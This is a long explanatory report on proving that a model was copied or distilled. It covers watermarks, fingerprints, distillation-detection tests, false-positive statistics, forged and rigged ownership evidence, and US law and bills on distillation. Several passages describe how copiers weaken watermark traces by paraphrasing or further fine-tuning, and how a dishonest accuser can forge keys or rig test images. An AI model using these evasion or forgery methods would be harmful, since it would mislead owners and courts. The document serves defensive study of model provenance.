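With so many images, a small error in the thresholds could produce a false accusation. If 2% of unseen images fell below them instead of 1%, an honest model would have about 100 hits. The method therefore also requires the suspect model to differ clearly from public reference models that had no access to the evidence set. This requirement protects honest developers only if the reference models resemble theirs.

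The examiner needs the suspect model's weights, and the evidence set must stay secret. The method covers thieves who fine-tune, prune or quantize stolen weights, but not developers who train a model from scratch. The experiments include distillation only as a borderline case.

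## Detecting distillation of language models

Tests that compare weights can't link a language model to the one it was distilled from, and the tests for classifiers don't apply directly. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so the owner can count how often two models give the same label. A language model writes one token at a time, usually picking each at random according to the probabilities it computes, and it can answer the same question correctly in many different wordings. Long answers rarely match exactly even if one model was distilled from the other, while short factual answers often match between models trained independently.

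A language model also learns from many sources. Its developer usually starts with a network pretrained on a huge amount of public text, some of it written by other models, and then fine-tunes it on a mixture of human and machine writing. The owner's answers may make up only a few percent of that mixture. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) note in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that people paid to write training examples have used ChatGPT to do it, so a developer can train on a competitor's output by accident.

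Simple measures of similarity fail under these conditions. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 19 students themselves and checked which of four candidate teachers had written the text to which each student assigned the highest probability. This method identified the true teacher for two students, fewer than random guessing would. It can fail because some text is easy for any model to predict, whoever wrote it.

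An owner could instead train the model to give secret answers to secret questions, much like a trigger set. But Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, found that an operator who expects such a test can evade most of ten published language-model fingerprinting methods while keeping the model useful. Most of those methods were also designed to identify stolen weights, and a distilled student contains none of the owner's weights.

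### Watermark radioactivity

Owners can mark the text itself. Sander and colleagues call a watermark radioactive if models trained on the marked text pick up a trace of it. In their main experiments, the owner's service does the following for every token:

1. It feeds the two previous tokens and a secret key into a hash function, which selects a random-looking quarter of the vocabulary as the "green" tokens.
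2. It adds 3 to the logit of every green token.
3. It picks the next token from the new probabilities.

Adding 3 to a logit multiplies that token's weight in the softmax by about 20. If the green tokens together had 25% of the probability, they now have 87%. If a token that isn't green had 99.9% of the probability, the green tokens rise only from 0.1% to 2%, so the watermark rarely forces a wrong word.

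A student trained on the marked text learns a weak preference for green tokens, but only after pairs of tokens that occurred in that text, because each pair has its own green list. To detect the preference, the owner prompts the suspect model with text similar to what it may have trained on and uses the key to count the green tokens in its answers.

A model that never saw marked text should produce about 25% green tokens, and the binomial formula gives the chance of a higher count. Suppose a suspect produces 28%:

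| Tokens scored | Green tokens expected | Green tokens found | Chance of at least this many without marked training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 28 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 280 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,800 | less than one in 100 billion |

The excess of green-list tokens is too small to notice in a single answer but clear across a few hundred. The calculation also avoids the main weakness of dataset inference, because it doesn't depend on how independent models behave. The green lists come from a secret random key, so a model that was never trained on marked text should not favour them, however much it resembles the owner's model.

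The scored tokens must be independent of one another and of the prompt. Sander and colleagues therefore score each combination of two preceding tokens and a next token only once. They also skip any preceding pair that appears in the prompt, because the prompts are marked text and a suspect model may repeat phrases from them. With the first rule alone, models trained on unmarked text had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ when the owner could see only their answers, so the test would falsely accuse honest developers. With both rules the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

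In their main experiment, Sander and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to generate 100,000 marked and unmarked instruction-answer pairs, then fine-tuned the older Llama 1 7B on various mixtures of them. The test works better if the owner kept the answers it sold to the suspect model's developer and can see that model's output probabilities.

| What the owner has | Share of marked training data | p-value |
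|---|---|---|
| The suspect's probabilities and the answers sold | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| The suspect's text and the answers sold | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The suspect's probabilities only | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| The suspect's text only | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

The text-only tests scored 600,000 tokens, which takes roughly 10,000 queries.

A second round of fine-tuning on human writing weakened the trace without removing it. With 10% marked data and access to probabilities, the p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. In another experiment, a student trained on marked English text gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ when prompted in English, but between about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ and 0.008 when prompted in other languages. The owner therefore needs some idea of what the student learned.

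A positive result shows that the suspect model was trained on marked text, but not that its developer queried the owner's model. The developer may have collected marked answers that the owner's customers published on the web. Such answers would normally make up a small share of the training data, but the test can detect small shares.

### Antidistillation fingerprinting

The green-list watermark raises the scores of unlikely green tokens as much as those of likely ones, so strong settings damage the text. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) adjust token scores according to what a student model would learn. They adapt antidistillation sampling, a 2025 method by Savani and colleagues for making a model's answers harmful to train on. That method uses a proxy, a small model that stands in for the unknown student, and favours tokens that would make the proxy worse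 if it trained on them. Xu and colleagues instead favour tokens that would make the proxy more likely to produce green tokens.

Calculating this effect exactly would require a separate pass through the proxy for every token in the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues simplify it by assuming that training affects all logits equally and independently, which is exactly true only if the proxy trains nothing but its last layer. The change to the teacher's logit for token t is then λ times

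Δ_t = q_t · (G_t − L),

where q_t is the proxy's probability for the token, G_t is 1 for green tokens and 0 for the rest, and L is the proxy's total probability for all green tokens. The owner sets the strength λ. Suppose the text so far is "She opened the" and the proxy considers four words:

| Next word | Proxy's probability | Green? | Ordinary watermark | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.50 | yes | raised | 0.175 |
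| window | 0.30 | no | unchanged | −0.195 |
| box | 0.15 | yes | raised by the same amount | 0.053 |
| letter | 0.05 | no | unchanged | −0.033 |

The method pushes hard on "door" and "window", where the choice is open and either word fits, and hardly touches "letter".

To test a suspect model, the owner measures g, the model's average probability of producing a green token over n contexts. If half the vocabulary is green, the p-value is at most exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²). With 10,000 contexts and g = 0.52, this bound is e⁻⁸, or about one in 3,000.

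Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as the teacher and Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy. In the hardest setting, the student was Llama-3.2-3B, and the owner saw only the student's text and didn't have its training answers. The researchers trained 100 students on fingerprinted answers to school maths problems and 100 on ordinary answers from the same teacher. At a threshold that flagged none of the ordinary students, the new method caught 55% of the fingerprinted ones and the green-list watermark caught 24%. With only 100 ordinary students, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 3%.

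Both methods made the teacher much less accurate at these settings. It solved 67% of the problems with the new fingerprint and 66% with the green lists, against about 80% at milder settings of either. Few owners would accept that loss for every customer, and Xu and colleagues expect owners to fingerprint only the answers to suspicious requests. The student would then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and both methods weakened as the marked share fell. The new one still worked better except at small shares, where neither worked well.

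The hardest setting was also easier than it sounds, because the owner tested the students with new answers to the same maths problems they had trained on. A real owner may not know which questions a copier asked.

### Watermark Basins

Counting green tokens relies on short token sequences recurring, and they recur less often if the watermark depends on more preceding tokens. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) instead looked for traces of the watermark in the student's weights. They trained two copies of the same network, one on watermarked answers and one on unmarked answers from the same teacher. Both students' weights moved in a direction that reflected the task, and the watermarked student's weights also moved slightly in a second direction that depended on the key. Moving the weights a small step back along the second direction erased the watermark, but much larger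 steps along the first did not. They call the region where the watermark persists a basin.

An owner without the suspect's weights can estimate the same direction from its text:

1. Collect the suspect's answers to 1,900 questions on one subject.
2. Feed them to a small, fixed model, the probe, and calculate how training on them would adjust its weights.
3. Do the same with the teacher's answers marked with the real key, and again with 999 decoy keys that the owner never used.
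4. Subtract the 100 main directions in which 43 unrelated public models differ, since these reflect the task and not the key.
5. Rank the keys by how closely their adjustments point the same way as the suspect's.

The p-value is the real key's rank divided by 1,000. If four decoys score higher, it is 0.005.

For each length of watermark window, Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 students, 50 for each of 24 designs with between 135 million and 8.2 billion weights. All had learned maths from 1,900 marked answers. These are the shares caught at a p-value of 0.001:

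| Preceding tokens that determine the watermark | Watermark Basins | Counting test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

The ranking guarantees the stated false positive rate only on average over all keys, but an owner has just one. On the 43 public models, a typical key gave false alarms 4.3% of the time at the 5% level, though the worst keys did so 23% to 26% of the time. An owner should therefore try a key on unrelated models before relying on it. In a separate control, the test flagged none of 50 student models trained on unmarked answers from the same teacher.

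The owner doesn't need to know the student model's design or the copier's questions, but does need to guess what subject the questions covered. Chang and colleagues tested 100 student models trained on maths for the three-token watermark, at a 1% false positive rate. The test caught 83% of them with questions from the dataset they were trained on, 38% with a second maths dataset, 10% with school maths problems, 4% with programming questions and 1% with general chat.

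Detection depends just as much on how the copier trains the student. The test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training data was marked, and caught over 90% of students when at least 75% was. It caught every student trained with a large adapter but only 16% of those trained with a small one. Further fine-tuning on unmarked text cut detection to between 1% and 4%, while reinforcement learning left it at 93% or more. Chang and colleagues say the test mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, but it caught only 24% of the copies built on Qwen3-8B-Base with the three-token watermark, even though that model solved 87% of school maths problems after distillation.

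### Shadow models

Owners who didn't mark their text have to estimate how independent models behave. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, did this by training shadow models, which are practice models like the ones owners make for conferrable examples. They used Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the starting point for every other model. Fifty shadows learned from the teacher's written-out reasoning on 500 questions, and 50 independent shadows learned only from reference answers to the same questions.

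The owner then measures how probable the teacher's reasoning is under each shadow and under the suspect. For each question, the two groups of shadows give two bell curves, and the evidence is the logarithm of the ratio between their heights at the suspect's score. Suppose the distilled shadows average −0.6 on a question and the independent ones −0.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the suspect scores −0.65. The evidence is

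(0.15² − 0.05²) / (2 × 0.3²) = 0.11,

which makes distillation only about 12% likelier. But 500 questions like this one add up to about 56, which is overwhelming if the questions are independent.

Scores on single questions distinguished distilled models from independent ones with a ROC AUC of 0.64 to 0.67, while total scores across questions separated the two groups perfectly. The test caught every distilled suspect and flagged no independent one. Its p-value can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02, because it ranks the suspect among 50 independent shadow models. A p-value of one in a million would require 999,999 shadow models.

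The test also requires the owner to draw questions from the suspect's training data, for example from the owner's query logs, and to train the shadows with the same procedure as the suspect. A copier can weaken the evidence by having a model paraphrase the reasoning before training the suspect on it. The test still flagged suspects trained this way at the 5% level, but they scored closer to the independent shadows.

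The independent shadows never saw any model's reasoning, so part of the difference may come from learning to write out reasoning at all. Chen and Du didn't test the harder case of a competitor who trained on a different model's reasoning.

### DistillTrace

DistillTrace measures how probable the suspect's answers are under the teacher. Huang, Tong and Chen (2026) developed it in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* for models that handle images as well as text. The owner sends the same 200 queries to the suspect and four independent reference models. For each answer, the owner averages the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), that the teacher gives to its tokens. For each query, the owner then subtracts the reference models' average from the suspect's. If the teacher gives every token of the suspect's answer a probability of 0.9 and every token of the others' answers 0.8, the difference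 is 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones.

Huang and colleagues made 64 distilled students by combining four teachers, four data sets and four student designs. DistillTrace had a ROC AUC of 0.85 and detected 33% of the students at a 1% false positive rate. Seven older language-model fingerprints, including HuRef and REEF, had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51 on the same students, which is no better than guessing.

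The owner doesn't need access to the suspect's probabilities, and 200 queries cost about $0.57. But the queries must resemble the task on which the student was distilled. Ordinary choices by the suspect's operator also make the test less accurate. The AUC fell to 0.70 with different system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and to 0.71 with different sampling settings. In both cases the test detected only 10% to 12% of students at a 1% false positive rate.

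Like dataset inference, this test can lead an owner to falsely accuse an honest developer. A model that was not distilled from the teacher could still get a very small p-value if it happens to write more like the teacher than the four reference models do, so the owner would have to choose those models carefully.

### Tests on publicly accused models

No test of a suspect model's output is known to have settled a public accusation of distillation. Anthropic based its accusations of February 2026 on signs in the query traffic. Watermarks can't show whether a student model was trained on the exchanges it reported then because, according to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks text only from Claude models released since August 2026.

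Rawat and colleagues tested well-known models directly. Their method compares the suspect with an earlier version of itself and measures how much more probable each candidate teacher's text has become under the newer version. If the average loss on teacher A's text fell from 0.9 to 0.6 between versions, and the loss on teacher B's text fell from 0.8 to 0.7, A leads by 0.2. A large lead suggests that the developer trained the newer version on A's answers.

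The method picked the right teacher from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from DeepSeek-R1. Deciding whether the teacher was among the candidates at all was harder. Rawat and colleagues tested this by setting the threshold without examples from a given teacher, then removing that teacher from the list. The test wrongly named another candidate as the teacher for five of 19 students.

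They then tried it on three disputed or undocumented cases, which they describe as preliminary:

- For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 led clearly. R1 came out between QwQ's preview version and its final release, so the timing fits.
- For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. The test for o1's unusual characters also gave a positive result, but the gap was more than 12 times as large as in students deliberately trained on o1. Part of it probably comes from other differences between R1 and the older DeepSeek model used for comparison.
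- For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest. No suitable earlier version exists, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and call the result highly uncertain.

One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation. The candidate models may also have been distilled from one another, so R1 could match one of them because both were distilled from the same model.

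The method depends heavily on the teacher's written-out reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the method failed to identify the teacher of any of the seven students. OpenAI and Anthropic don't show customers their models' full reasoning, but both companies could run such a test on their own records.

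## From a match score to an ownership claim

Suppose a suspect model gives the answer the owner predicted on 42 of 100 test questions. To accuse its developer of copying, the owner has to show that an honest developer's model would rarely score that high and that nobody rigged the questions. If the dispute goes to court, the owner also has to name the law or contract that the copying broke.

### What an honest model scores

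The null hypothesis of an ownership test is that the suspect model is independent. In one test by Lukas and colleagues, independent ten-class models matched the owner's model on 42% of the conferrable examples, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The table shows the test result for a suspect with 42 matches when independent models are assumed to match at each of these rates.

| | Assumed match rate 10% | Measured match rate 42% |
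|---|---|---|
| Matches needed at the 5% level | 16 | 51 |
| Matches needed at one in a million | 28 | 67 |
| p-value of 42 matches | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.54 |

The score is ordinary for an honest model, but the wrong assumption makes it look like overwhelming proof of copying. Asking for stronger evidence doesn't help, because even at the one-in-a-million threshold of 28 matches, the owner would accuse 99.8% of honest developers. With the correct rate, the owner would still detect almost all copies here, because copies matched 85% of these examples and would almost always reach the required 67 matches.

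An average rate can mislead too, since independent models differ from one another. In the ImageNet experiment by Lukas and colleagues, one independent design matched 61% of the examples. A model like that would pass a threshold of 51 about 98% of the time. The owner therefore needs to compare the suspect's score with the whole range of scores from many independent models, including the kinds that honest competitors are likely to build.

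Liu and colleagues describe three ways to set a cutoff from such scores. A judge can use the highest score of any independent model, the lowest score of any extracted copy, or the average over both groups. For Adi and colleagues' abstract triggers on CIFAR-10, these cutoffs were 10%, 48% and 29%, respectively. The first catches the most copies but risks flagging an unusual independent model. The second depends on the lowest-scoring copy in the judge's own sample, so a thief can escape detection with a copy that scores only slightly lower. Liu and colleagues consider the average the most sensible choice in practice.

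### What a clean record is worth

A test that flags none of 120 independent models could still have a false positive rate well above zero. If the rate is r, the chance of no false alarms in 120 tries is (1 − r)¹²⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 2.5%. The result therefore rules out only rates above about 2.5% with 95% confidence.

At that rate, the chance that a flagged model is a copy depends on how common copies are among the models tested. If one suspect in 100 is a copy and the test catches every copy, testing 10,000 suspects would produce 100 correct flags and about 244 false ones, so a flagged model would have a 29% chance of being a copy.

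| Share of suspects that are copies | Chance that a flagged model is a copy |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% |
| 1 in 10 | 82% |
| 1 in 2 | 98% |

These figures are pessimistic, because the true false positive rate may be much lower than 2.5%. But if one suspect in 100 is a copy, an owner who wants flags to be right 95% of the time would need to test about 5,600 independent models without a false positive.

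Other evidence can serve the same purpose with less work. When MiniCPM's developers tested Llama3-V, they already knew that it used their tokenizer's unpublished symbols, so the case belonged near the bottom of the table before anyone ran a test. A second ownership test adds less, because a model that wasn't copied but happens to resemble the source will tend to be flagged by both tests. A second flag would raise the chance of copying from 29% to 94% if the two tests' false alarms were unrelated.

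The same problem affects the 120 models. If they share training images and designs, they don't count as 120 separate draws. Suppose there are six designs with 20 models each, and the results of two models of the same design have a correlation of 0.1. The 120 models then carry about as much information as

120 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 41

unrelated ones. The highest rate that a clean record leaves open rises from 2.5% to 7%, and the 29% chance falls to 13%.

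Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *FIT-Print* that their new fingerprint raised no false alarms in 144 tests of independent models. These tests can't show that its false positive rate is anywhere near zero. They used only 48 models, all derived from four source models, and for each source, the models derived from the other three counted as independent. Two of those three sources had been trained on a different task (dog breeds instead of flowers, or the reverse), so models derived from them are easy to recognize as independent. The tests were still hard enough to reveal false alarms in some older methods, with IPGuard flagging 30.6% of the independent models and SAC 39.6%.

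### A certificate against extraction

Instead of estimating error rates from sample models, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CREDIT*, try to prove a limit on them. Their service adds random noise to every embedding it returns. The owner later runs a set of test images through the suspect and measures the mutual information between its embeddings and the source's noisy ones. This quantity is zero if the two have nothing to do with each other, and grows the better one predicts the other:

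I(U; V) = average of ln( p(u, v) / (p(u) · p(v)) ).

The noise puts a ceiling β on the score of any model:

β = nΔ² / (2σ²),

where n is the number of test images, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Δ is the largest distance between the embeddings of two neighbouring inputs. The threshold lies below this ceiling:

τ = β · (1 − ρ · exp(−Qβ / (η d n))).

Q is the number of queries the owner assumes the copier made, d is the length of the embedding, and ρ and η are constants between 0 and 1. A copier who sends more queries should get a closer copy, so the threshold rises with Q.

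In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the scores separated copies from independent models perfectly for four network designs. Adi's triggers, entangled triggers, IPGuard and another fingerprint reached ROC AUCs of only 0.41 to 0.80 on the same task. The noise lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 95.7% to 94.7%. Shen and colleagues also altered a copy to make its embeddings less like the source's while losing at most 10% of its accuracy. The copy's score fell from 2.29 to 2.20, and the test still recognized it. These results are about ranking and don't give the error rates at the certified threshold.

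The certificate limits the chance of accusing an independent model to

exp( −2nτ² / (2(2k + 1) ln n)² ),

where k is a setting of the method that estimates the mutual information. Shen and colleagues use 1,000 test images and report that k makes little difference between 3 and 10. With k = 3, the most favourable of these values, a threshold of 2.29 gives a limit of 33%. To catch the copy that scored 2.29, the owner has to set the threshold lower still, which loosens the limit. At 1.14, halfway to zero, the formula promises only that false accusations and missed copies each stay below 76%. About 6,700 test images would bring the 33% down to 1%, provided the copy's score stayed the same.

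The formula also takes for granted that the source shares almost no information with an independent model, which Shen and colleagues define as one trained from scratch on unrelated data. A competitor's model for the same task doesn't fit that definition. Take two honest ten-class models that give the same label to 90% of images, with the classes equally common and the disagreements spread evenly. Their labels alone share

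ln 10 − 0.325 − 0.1 × ln 9 = 1.76

units of information, and the embeddings from which the models compute those labels must share at least as much. Shen and colleagues measured only 0.04 to 0.05 for an independent model, so their estimator probably misses most of the shared information. If honest models really averaged 1.76, the formula would limit false alarms at a threshold of 2.29 to 94%, which is no protection. A suspect's operator would also have to hand over embeddings, and many services never return them.

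### Forged keys and rigged questions

All these calculations assume that the accuser chose the test honestly. A dishonest accuser can examine a model first and then search for a key that fits it. This is easy with Uchida's watermark because its key consists of random numbers. The accuser draws random rows and keeps those that extract the wanted bits from the suspect's weights. Half of all rows extract the wanted bit, so about 512 draws yield a key that extracts a chosen 256-bit message from an unrelated model, even though the apparent odds against such a match are 2²⁵⁶ to one.

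A thief can also train a second watermark into a stolen model. The owner's triggers and the thief's then both work, so the judge sees two seemingly valid claims to the same model. Researchers call this an ambiguity attack.

A dated commitment settles most such disputes. The owner runs their name, the model, the test inputs and the labels through a cryptographic function and publishes the short result on a public board that records the date. Nobody can read the contents from it, and the owner can't change them later without changing the result. In the procedure that Liu and colleagues set out, the judge accepts a claim only if it passes four checks:

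1. The source model gives the predicted answers.
2. The suspect gives enough of them too.
3. The model and the test inputs match the commitment.
4. The commitment is older than any commitment by the suspect's developer.

A forger needs the model before making a false claim to it, so the forger's registered date comes after the real owner's. This protects only developers who register their models, and Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a registered date when they wrote. A trusted party or a blockchain must also keep the dates.

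Their own attack gets past all four checks because the accuser prepares the evidence before the victim's model exists. The accuser collects images like those a competitor would use, then trains their own model and some practice models. Next, the accuser alters ordinary photographs until all these models make the same mistake. An honest user of the conferrable fingerprint throws out images that fool independent models, but this accuser keeps only those. The accuser publishes a dated commitment to the images and waits for a competitor to release a model that makes the same mistakes.

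The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, where the accuser's model and the honest suspect had different designs and were trained on separate images. The first three columns of figures show the three cutoffs for an honestly made key.

| Method | Highest match of an independent model | Average cutoff | Lowest match of a copy | Honest suspect's match with the rigged key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi's triggers | 10.0% | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
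| Entangled triggers | 1.8% | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| DAWN | 1.0% | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Conferrable examples | 28.0% | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |

At the average cutoff, every test wrongly identified the honest suspect as a copy. Only the strictest cutoff offered any protection. In this setting, it cleared the suspect under DAWN and one other watermark, whose copies matched every trigger.

Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, Rekognition. They trained their own model on a public collection of celebrity photographs and knew nothing about Amazon's model. The service gave the rigged answer to 68% of their images, above the average cutoff for every method they tested. Those cutoffs came from models trained on the same celebrity photographs.

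The attack takes little computing time. On CIFAR-10 it took about 14 minutes to make the images, plus 18 minutes to train each of ten practice models. An accuser whose own model was 75% accurate could still claim ownership of a competitor's model that was 86.3% accurate. But the accuser needs images like the ones the competitor trained on, so models trained on rare or private data may be safer.

Shao and colleagues manipulated methods that compare patterns of answers, such as ModelDiff and SAC, by altering photographs so that every good model classified them correctly and with high confidence. The models' answers then look alike whether or not one is a copy. On dog photographs, the average ModelDiff distance between the source and independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for copies. The attack was weaker on a third method, Zest, where the distance fell from 0.177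 to 0.114, still above the 0.095 average for copies.

### Keeping the accuser honest

The judge can check the accuser's questions by testing them on independent models that the judge has trained. If those models fail as well, the questions are rigged. An accuser might get around this by querying the judge's models to build questions that those models don't fail, so Liu and colleagues suggest that judges limit how often anyone can bring a case, or make bringing one expensive.

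An ownership test is safer when the judge writes the questions. Fingerprint questions come from the finished source model, so the judge can write them after a dispute starts, as long as the owner committed to the model in advance. Waiting also avoids preparing questions that most owners will never use. With a trigger-set watermark, the judge has to supply the triggers before the owner trains the model, so every owner needs the judge's help for every model, even one that nobody ever steals. Having the judge write the questions doesn't work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries, or for dataset inference, whose evidence is the owner's own training data.

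In principle, the accuser could also supply a mathematical proof that a computer followed the prescribed steps. For a fingerprint, the proof would have to cover the training of the source model too, since a dishonest accuser could rig the model instead of the questions. Proving the training would take a prohibitive amount of computation. For a watermark, the proof wouldn't help, because the accuser picks the trigger images by hand before any computation starts.

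Honest developers can partly defend themselves with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it cut the match with rigged images from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and took 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. A developer can also keep intermediate versions of the model and records of the data used at each step, so a judge can retrace the training. Liu and colleagues point out that other researchers have forged such records with less work than real training takes, so the records also need an early date.

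Shao and colleagues make the rigging harder by changing what counts as a match. In their method FIT-Print, the owner registers a target pattern in advance, for example a logo of 16 × 16 black and white squares, which gives 256 bits. The owner then alters a set of images slightly until the source's answers spell out the logo. In one version, each bit compares the model's probabilities for an altered image with its probabilities for the original:

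bit = sign of (cosine similarity − 0.924).

The similarity is 1 if the two sets of probabilities are in the same proportions. Suppose a model gives an original photograph probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

| Answer to the altered image | Similarity | Bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.27, 0.03 | 1.00 | + |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.59 | − |

A suspect counts as a copy if it gets at least 176 of the 256 bits right. All 48 copies met this threshold, including the extracted ones, and none got more than 22.7% of the bits wrong. Independent models got about half wrong on average. Shao and colleagues also tested a dishonest accuser's strategy by adding independent models to the ones used to prepare the images, but this hardly changed independent models' scores.

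The method's stated false positive rate of one in a billion holds only if every bit is a coin flip for an honest model, which is not the case under the formula. If the accuser leaves an image unaltered, the similarity is exactly 1 and the bit is a plus for every model. An accuser could therefore match any model by using unaltered images and choosing a pattern of all pluses. Very small alterations would probably still produce mostly pluses on honest models. A pattern with equal numbers of pluses and minuses avoids the problem, because a model that always gives a plus matches only half the bits. The party that registers the fingerprints should therefore choose the pattern or reject unbalanced ones.

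### What the law protects

Whether a copy is unlawful depends on how the copier made it. Someone who takes secret weights is in the weakest legal position. According to Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law*, model weights, training data and training methods clearly qualify as trade secrets if the company guards them. The law then forbids acquiring them by improper means such as theft or espionage.

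Distillation is harder to fit into trade secret law, because the company deliberately shows customers its model's answers. Competitors may generally study what they have lawfully obtained. It is unsettled whether sending millions of queries to train a rival model is aggressive market research or improper means. Using false accounts makes the copier's position worse.

Copyright gives owners little help. US copyright law requires a human author, as a court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, so a model's answers probably aren't protected. Copyright also doesn't cover methods of operation, and US courts have allowed companies to take a rival's software apart to learn how it works. According to slides from DePaul College of Law, weights usually don't count as original works, and courts have not decided whether distillation is fair use, the US exception that allows some copying without permission.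 If weights have no copyright, owners who release them openly may have to enforce their licences as contracts.

Contracts are the most direct legal route against distillation. Most leading AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and copiers often work through resellers, proxies and companies in other countries. The owner also has to prove who ran the accounts and what harm they did, and a match score can't show either. Request logs can help identify the client, as can the deliberately wrong answers that DAWN returns to some queries.

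A patent protects a method whether or not a rival copied it, but the company has to publish the method to get the patent, and someone who distills the company's model may never use that method.

The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a Washington think tank, doubts that existing US laws on computer fraud and trade secrets can deal with coordinated, state-backed extraction. Both laws target individual wrongdoers whom a court can reach. An American court's judgment may have little effect on a company in China, which helps explain why Congress has turned to sanctions.

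### Bills in Congress

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) was introduced in the House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. Its stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed-source, American-owned models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow it to impose sanctions on them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 22 April by 43 votes to 0, according to the legislative tracker The Lobby. The White House issued a memorandum on foreign distillation campaigns the next day.

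The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expects the bill to cost $35 million through 2031 if Congress provides the money. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

Publicly listing a company as a copier is an accusation with serious consequences. Officials who relied on match scores alone would have the same problem as any owner who screens many models, because a false positive rate of 2.5% could put more honest companies on the list than guilty ones. Checking query logs, payment records and account details as well would make the list much safer.

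A second House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, by the Republican Pat Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks. It covers attackers from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. The bill was new in late October 2026. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. Neither bill would settle a dispute between two American companies.

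### Is distillation theft?

Those who call distillation theft begin with an economic argument. Harrigan told Johnson that rivals can stay six to 12 months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of the spending if they "just distill and steal". The Center for Data Innovation adds that distilled models can support an adversary's military and may inherit the original model's abilities without its safety guardrails. On this view, companies will eventually stop investing if they can't protect their investment.

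The opposing argument is that a distiller takes nothing the owner is entitled to keep. Monash Lens compares the distiller to a student who attends every lecture by a brilliant professor and builds a course from the notes. The professor still has everything they had before. The US Supreme Court also ruled in *Feist v. Rural*, a case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone creates no exclusive right under copyright law.

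Critics also see a double standard, because American companies trained their models on other people's writing and many authors and publishers are suing them for it. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, notes that the US Justice Department backed OpenAI in one of these cases on 1 September 2026, calling its training on copyrighted text "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. Eight days later, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of malicious distillation.

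The two positions are legally consistent, because fair use is a defence against copyright claims and the agencies' complaint is about access and terms of use. They are harder to reconcile as a matter of fairness. If an AI company may learn from a newspaper without paying because learning isn't copying, it is difficult to explain why a rival that learns from the company's answers is stealing them.

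The lecture comparison leaves out how the copiers got access. In the reported campaigns, they used false identities and proxies to get into a service that had barred them, and they broke its terms. War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, places the wrong in that fraud rather than in the training method. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy paper by IAPS, a think tank that favours sanctions, similarly distinguishes an attack from legitimate use by the intent to extract a model's abilities in breach of the provider's terms. The NSA, CISA and FBI also call distillation a legitimate and useful technique in AI research. Hansen, by contrast, defines distillation as involving false accounts, which leaves no room for a legitimate form.

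This middle position creates a practical problem for owners, because evidence of fraud appears in account records but not in the model. A student model trained on answers bought honestly could have the same weights as one trained on answers obtained through fake accounts. The position also leaves open whether a company should be able to forbid learning from its answers at all. A provider can write almost anything into its terms, so treating every breach as theft would let companies create new property rights by contract.

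Part of the disagreement is over how much distillation matters. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much it contributes before they lock in new restrictions. War on the Rocks credits the Chinese companies with some advances of their own, such as Moonshot's systems of many cooperating agents, and expects a crackdown to slow Chinese progress without stopping it. The three US agencies give distillation much more weight. Detection tests can't settle this yet, because they can show that a student model learned from a teacher but not how much worse the student would have been without one.
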